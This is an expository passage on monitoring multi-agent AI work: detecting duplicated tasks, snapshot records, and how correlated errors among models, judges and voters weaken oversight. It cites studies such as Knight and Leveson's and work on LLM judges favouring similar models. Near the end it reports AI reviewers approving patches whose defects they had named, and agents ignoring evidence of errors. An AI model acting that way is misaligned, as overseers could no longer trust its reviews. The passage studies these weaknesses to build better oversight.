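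False alarms also become more common as a project grows, because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Suppose ten of these are real duplicates, and the comparison finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. The observer then has about 58 pairs to examine, and about 49 of them are false alarms. With 1,000 tasks, there are 499,500 pairs, and the same error rate produces about 5,000 false alarms.

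The observer can reduce the number of false alarms by comparing tasks only within groups. If it divides 100 tasks into ten groups of ten, it has 450 pairs to compare and can expect four or five false alarms. But it will miss duplicates in different groups, such as when two agents write the same date-handling function for different parts of a program.

The third step removes many of the remaining false alarms with a test suited to the kind of work. If two bug reports look alike, a developer can fix the first bug and see whether the second still occurs. For two functions, a program can run both on the same inputs, although matching results don't prove that they agree on all others. For two research reports, the observer can compare the claims and sources. If a test like this rejected 90% of the false alarms and kept all nine duplicates, about 14 pairs would remain, and 64% of them would be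 duplicates.

Even two equivalent pieces of work may both belong in the project. Hephaestus compares tasks only within the same phase, because an agent may analyse the login system once to learn how it works and again to look for security flaws. This rule prevents some false alarms, but it doesn't identify deliberate replication within a phase. To do that, the observer needs a record of why each task exists, or has to ask whoever assigned it.

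The observer must also avoid discarding both copies. In *TIDE*, a model grouped reports that described the same problem and, from each group, kept the one with the best evidence. This is a sensible rule for finished reports, but for work in progress it may be better to keep the version closest to completion and give the other agent a different task.

### Records from different moments

An observer also has a local view. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that if two situations look the same to a monitor, and only one of them has a fault, the monitor can't both catch every fault and avoid every false alarm. The argument about agent A therefore applies to its observer too. Even an observer with access to every agent's records may be unable to tell two situations apart, because it usually reads the records at slightly different times.

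Suppose agent A is writing the login tests and hands the job to agent B at 10:01. An observer who reads A's log at 10:00 and B's log at 10:02 finds each agent writing the tests and wrongly concludes that they are duplicating work. If the observer reads the logs in the opposite order, it finds B idle at 10:00 and A idle at 10:02, and concludes that nobody is writing the tests. A coordinator that acts on this second conclusion may assign the job to a third agent, which would then duplicate B's work.

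*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates the same problem with a token that two processes pass back and forth. There is always exactly one token, but a careless observer can count two or none. The paper compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, where the scene is too large for one picture and the birds keep moving.

The Chandy-Lamport snapshot algorithm doesn't require the processes to stop or share a clock. When a process records its state, it immediately sends a marker to every process it can send messages to, before sending them anything else. If a process receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state, it does so before reading any later message from that sender. Each process also records messages that arrive after it has recorded its own state but before the sender's marker arrives. The sender sent those messages before recording its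 own state, so the combined record shows them as still in transit.

In the example, if A records that it is writing the tests and then hands the job to B, its marker reaches B before the job does. B must therefore record that it is idle before it takes the job, and the combined record correctly shows one agent writing the tests. The method works only if no message is lost and messages between two processes arrive in the order they were sent. Ordinary software should handle the markers, since a language model might forget to send one.

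The combined record may show a situation that never existed at any single moment, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through it between the start and the end of the recording. This makes the record reliable for what they call stable properties, which stay true once they become true. "A and B have both written the login tests" is a stable property, because later events can't change what the agents have done. If the record shows that both have written the tests, they have done so by the time the recording ends. If the record doesn't show this, they hadn't both written the tests when the recording began, but B may have finished since.

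If agents A and B are both writing the login tests, that can change at any time, because either agent can stop. A record that shows both at work doesn't guarantee that both are still working, or even that they ever worked at the same time. An outside observer can therefore be most certain about duplicates that are already finished, when it is too late to save the effort. To prevent duplication, the observer needs current information or control over who starts which task.

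### Intentions, context and cost

Records also leave out much of what agents intend and why. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents work towards shared goals. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory, and it condenses the memory when it gets too long. This process tends to keep conclusions and lose doubts and reasons. An observer who reads that two agents checked the same document can't tell whether the second had a reason to distrust the first check. An observer also can't see a plan that an agent hasn't written down, as in the CORAL run where two agents chose the same next feature.

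Collecting fuller records solves only part of the problem, because an observer that runs on a language model also has a limited context. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave the Advisor access to the full record of experiments instead of a summary. It could make up to 32 requests per round and read up to 320,000 characters. The Advisor did worse with this access than with the summary. On the kernel task, the agents' progress fell by 23% from the earlier saved state and by 69% from the later one. However, a summary can omit the detail that would reveal a duplicate.

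Looking for duplicates is worthwhile only if it saves more money than examining the alarms costs. Suppose a duplicated task wastes $10 and examining each alarm costs $1. In the example with 100 tasks, catching nine duplicates before the work starts saves $90, and examining 58 alarms costs $58. If the project doubles to 200 tasks and has 20 duplicate pairs, catching 18 of them saves $180. But there are now 19,900 pairs to compare, and examining the roughly 217 alarms costs about $217, so the observer loses money unless it can make the comparison more accurate or compare fewer pairs.

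## When observers share the agents' mistakes

An outside observer can read every agent's work and still miss the errors that the agents missed. Suppose agent A writes a function that treats 2100 as a leap year, and agent B reviews it in a fresh context. If both run on the same model, and that model has not learned the rule for century years, B will approve the function because its review is not independent of A's work.

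Two observers are independent if learning that one has missed an error doesn't change the chance that the other has missed it. This has to hold for the errors that matter to the project. Two reviewers may notice different spelling mistakes and still overlook the same security flaw, which makes them a poor pair for a security review.

### How correlation weakens a check

Suppose a worker and a checker each miss a share p of all errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The share that both miss is

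p² + ρp(1 − p).

If an agent and an observer each miss 30% of redundancy cases and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3² = 9% of cases. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, both will miss 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6%.

Out of 1,000 errors, the worker misses 300. An independent checker would find 210 of those, but the correlated checker finds only 84. It misses 72% of them, even though it misses only 30% of errors in general. A developer who tested the checker on a random sample of errors would therefore greatly overestimate how many of the worker's missed errors it finds.

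Observers' misses can be correlated even if the observers have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two observers misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each then misses 30% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. Together they miss 13% of all errors, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent across all errors. Switching to a different model can remove a shared gap in knowledge, but errors that are hard for every model need a better checker or another method.

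### The effective number of observers

A common formula converts N correlated observers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Five observers with an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent observers. Adding more helps very little, because at this correlation the effective number stays below 2 no matter how many are added.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If N scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of N independent scores would have variance σ²/N, so averaging correlated scores is only as precise as averaging a smaller number of independent ones.

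For votes the formula is only a guide, because the result also depends on how often three or more observers are wrong together. Suppose three observers are each wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. The formula gives about 1.4 effective observers, but the majority's error rate can vary. If all three always get the same 20.5% or so of questions wrong, and each is wrong independently on 12% of the rest, the majority is wrong on 23.6% of questions. If instead all three give the same answer, right or wrong, on a random 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on 26.6%.

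### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voting program takes the majority's output. If each version failed on one input in a thousand, and the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million.

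Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million random inputs. It failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

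Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Based on the published statistics, independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of the points. More than one remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

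Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment had used a casual development process, too little testing and too small a problem. They also said that their own experiments had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had never tested for statistical independence, and that the critics' programs had failed more often than the Knight and Leveson programs wherever failure rates were available. They also argued that the critics' longer specifications dictated parts of the design, which made the programs more alike.

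That is one side's account of the dispute, but other evidence supports it. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA-led study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* used 20 programs and a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. One of the critics belonged to that research group.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority voting reduced failures a great deal, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million if their failures had been independent.

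For the most critical systems, experiments may not be able to show whether errors are independent. Aviation rules can require a failure rate below one in a billion hours, and a single program would take about 114,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify the assumption of independence at such rates. Most agents' errors are much more common than that, so developers can measure how often two agents miss the same errors.

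### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents and the original specification. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times.

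Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. Under the specification, each program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. The researchers could calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

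A majority vote of three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of that 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and voting is very good at correcting for a single bad program. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. About 44% of single programs failed at least once, and about 32% of groups of three still did, mainly because two of their programs often contained the same fault.

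### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Much larger studies have measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the published answers of hundreds of models. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

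Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One reason may be that the questions accurate models still get wrong tend to include a tempting wrong option. The models studied are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

A coordinator that compares two agents' answers can't detect an error this way if both give the *same* wrong answer. If one agent reports that a factory made 50,000 chips and another reports 500,000, at least one must be wrong, but if both wrongly report 50,000, the comparison shows no discrepancy. If two agents gave the same answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, comparing their answers would reveal only the other 40%.

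Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes marked their right answers wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this effect with a more careful measure of similarity. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

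similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

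Nine judge models then marked written answers from other models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of these questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

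The judges were marking other models' work, so this bias goes beyond leniency towards their own output. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased one.

### Measurements from 2026

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

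Using models from different families helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.46. Some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings, because people often disagreed about the sentences. But even on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

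All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and it was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent models would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that this kind of failure looks like successful corroboration, and advises treating unanimity in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign. Kohli's results don't support distrusting unanimity in general, because unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, while the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where any model disagreed.

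Larger groups don't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on three tasks of this kind and found that together they counted as 2.0 to 2.2 votes. When the goal was to reproduce the spread of human opinion instead of picking one correct label, the same 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

In the same study, replacing one or two of the most accurate models in groups of five or seven judges with lower-ranked ones made the groups' errors more varied. It also raised the accuracy of the vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. To choose replacements this way, a developer needs a set of questions with known answers.

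Newer models also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all got the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3%) wrong. A standard statistical model that used only the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.11%. The example of three voters showed the same weakness of pairwise correlations on a much smaller scale. But errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of the 16 may not be the models' mistakes.

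In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some pairs of models seem to make nearly independent errors on particular tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. But in Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of all 36 pairs, at 0.60. The two studies measured errors differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a pair's independence on one kind of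 work may not carry over to another.

Developers can also mistake a better checker for a more independent one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares reviews by the model that wrote some code with reviews by models from other companies, and acknowledges that its design can't separate independence from ability. If the outside reviewer finds more errors, it may simply be a stronger reviewer. To separate the two, a developer could compare reviewers with the same overall miss rate and count how many of the errors the worker missed each one finds.

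### A majority vote with a weak majority

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a vote of three models in a working system that reads a chemical's page on a European regulator's website and lists its official hazard statements. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B each read the pages of nine substances ten times. The system kept every statement that at least two models reported.

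For substances with two or more hazard statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69, and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70, so it protected the system from the weakest model but didn't clearly beat the best one. The failure occurred after a technical error left only two answers. The vote then required both to agree, but one omitted a statement.

The researchers also calculated how reliable such a system would be under different assumptions. If θ is the chance that the voting program itself fails and Φ is the chance that at least two models fail, the system's chance of failure is

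θ + (1 − θ)Φ.

Adding models cannot bring this below θ. With a voting program that failed on 5% of requests, the whole system's estimated failure rate was 8.3% to 10.8%, hardly better than the 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone.

The calculation allows for a common cause that makes all three models fail at once. The researchers did not measure what share of the best model's failures this cause accounts for, so they tried values from none to all. Across that range, the upper estimate of the system's failure rate rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This small rise doesn't show that shared errors are harmless, because the calculation ties the common cause to the best model's very low failure rate. It leaves out the more worrying case in which the two weaker models share a mistake and outvote the best one.

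The experiment provides little evidence about how common that case is. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others, and with only seven such substances, the lack of overlap could easily be due to chance.

### How discussion can remove independence

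Agents that start with different information can lose that advantage by talking to one another. In Anthropic's experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, and the shared facts pointed to the wrong one. Across 400 runs per model, only the groups running Mythos 5 did better than chance.

Anthropic compares this with research in which groups of people settle on what everyone already knows. Members either never mention facts only they know or don't press them once the others seem to agree. If three of four agents have adopted the conclusion in the first message after such a discussion, their votes add almost no evidence for it, even though the result can look like four separate judgements.

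Asking the agents to vote before they talk would probably not have solved the problem, because the misleading shared facts were in all four contexts from the start. The agents needed to pool their facts without copying one another's conclusions. Each agent could list what it knows before any of them states a preference, and another agent could then decide from the combined list. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time, so this could work well if the lists are complete. Anthropic did not report how the agents would have voted before the discussion, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage the discussion itself caused.

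### Does every observer need another observer?

Adding observers cannot guarantee a correct result if every observer also makes mistakes, since each one seems to need an observer of its own. But a project usually needs only an acceptably low error rate, and a few independent observers can achieve that. If each misses 30% of errors, 1,000 errors fall to 300 after one observer, 90 after two, 27 after three and about 8 after four.

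The chain fails when the observers have the same blind spots. Suppose 205 of the 1,000 errors are invisible to every copy of a model, and each copy misses 12% of the rest. One copy leaves about 300 errors and two leave about 216, as in the example with a correlation of 0.6. Three leave about 206, and adding more copies can't bring the number below 205. To find those 205 errors, the project needs a check that goes wrong for different reasons.

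Running the work is often the simplest such check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. A test compares the code's output with a required result. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, 216 of 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a way to reproduce the fault, such as an input and the output it produced. Anyone can rerun that example without trusting the reviewer's judgement.

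Tests check only some inputs, and they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. If the same model writes a leap-year function and its tests, the tests may wrongly require 29 days in February 2100, and the faulty function will pass. Knight and Leveson mention a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. They suggest that people who design tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. A test is more independent if its expected results come from another source, such as an official calendar.

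A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It doesn't learn from the text that models learn from, so it doesn't pick up their misconceptions from it. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a related tool, an automatic solver, to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code contained security flaws. When the same models reviewed their code for flaws, they missed 19 of the 89, or 21.3%. All the code in this test was faulty, so the result doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

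A formal proof can still prove the wrong statement. If an agent correctly proves that a function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, the checker will accept the proof, even though the user needed the full calendar rule. The checker can also contain a bug, but a small, widely used program is easier to examine than a new argument from a model each time.

Measurements provide evidence from outside the project. An agent that believes its change made a website faster can time the pages before and after. The timing could still be wrong if the clock is faulty or the agent measures the wrong server, and a correct timing doesn't show whether the pages display the right content. A trusted reference can also be wrong. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 27 programs and their reference program, though they thought such a fault very unlikely.

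People can also serve as observers, and their errors probably resemble a model's errors less than another model's would. But people's errors aren't independent of one another either. Kohli estimated that on the sentence tasks, ten people are equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, while the nine models are equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent models.

Better checks also have no effect if nobody acts on the results. In the study of code reviewers, Claude Haiku at one setting accepted 28 wrong patches and had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a Claude model to read the records. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A failed test should therefore block a change automatically, without relying on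 an agent to take the failure seriously.

None of these checks can find duplicated work by itself. Two agents can write the same date-handling function, and both versions can pass every test and satisfy the same proof. An observer has to compare the two versions and know what the project needs. If several observers use the same model to compare task descriptions, they may all miss the same duplicate because its descriptions are worded differently.
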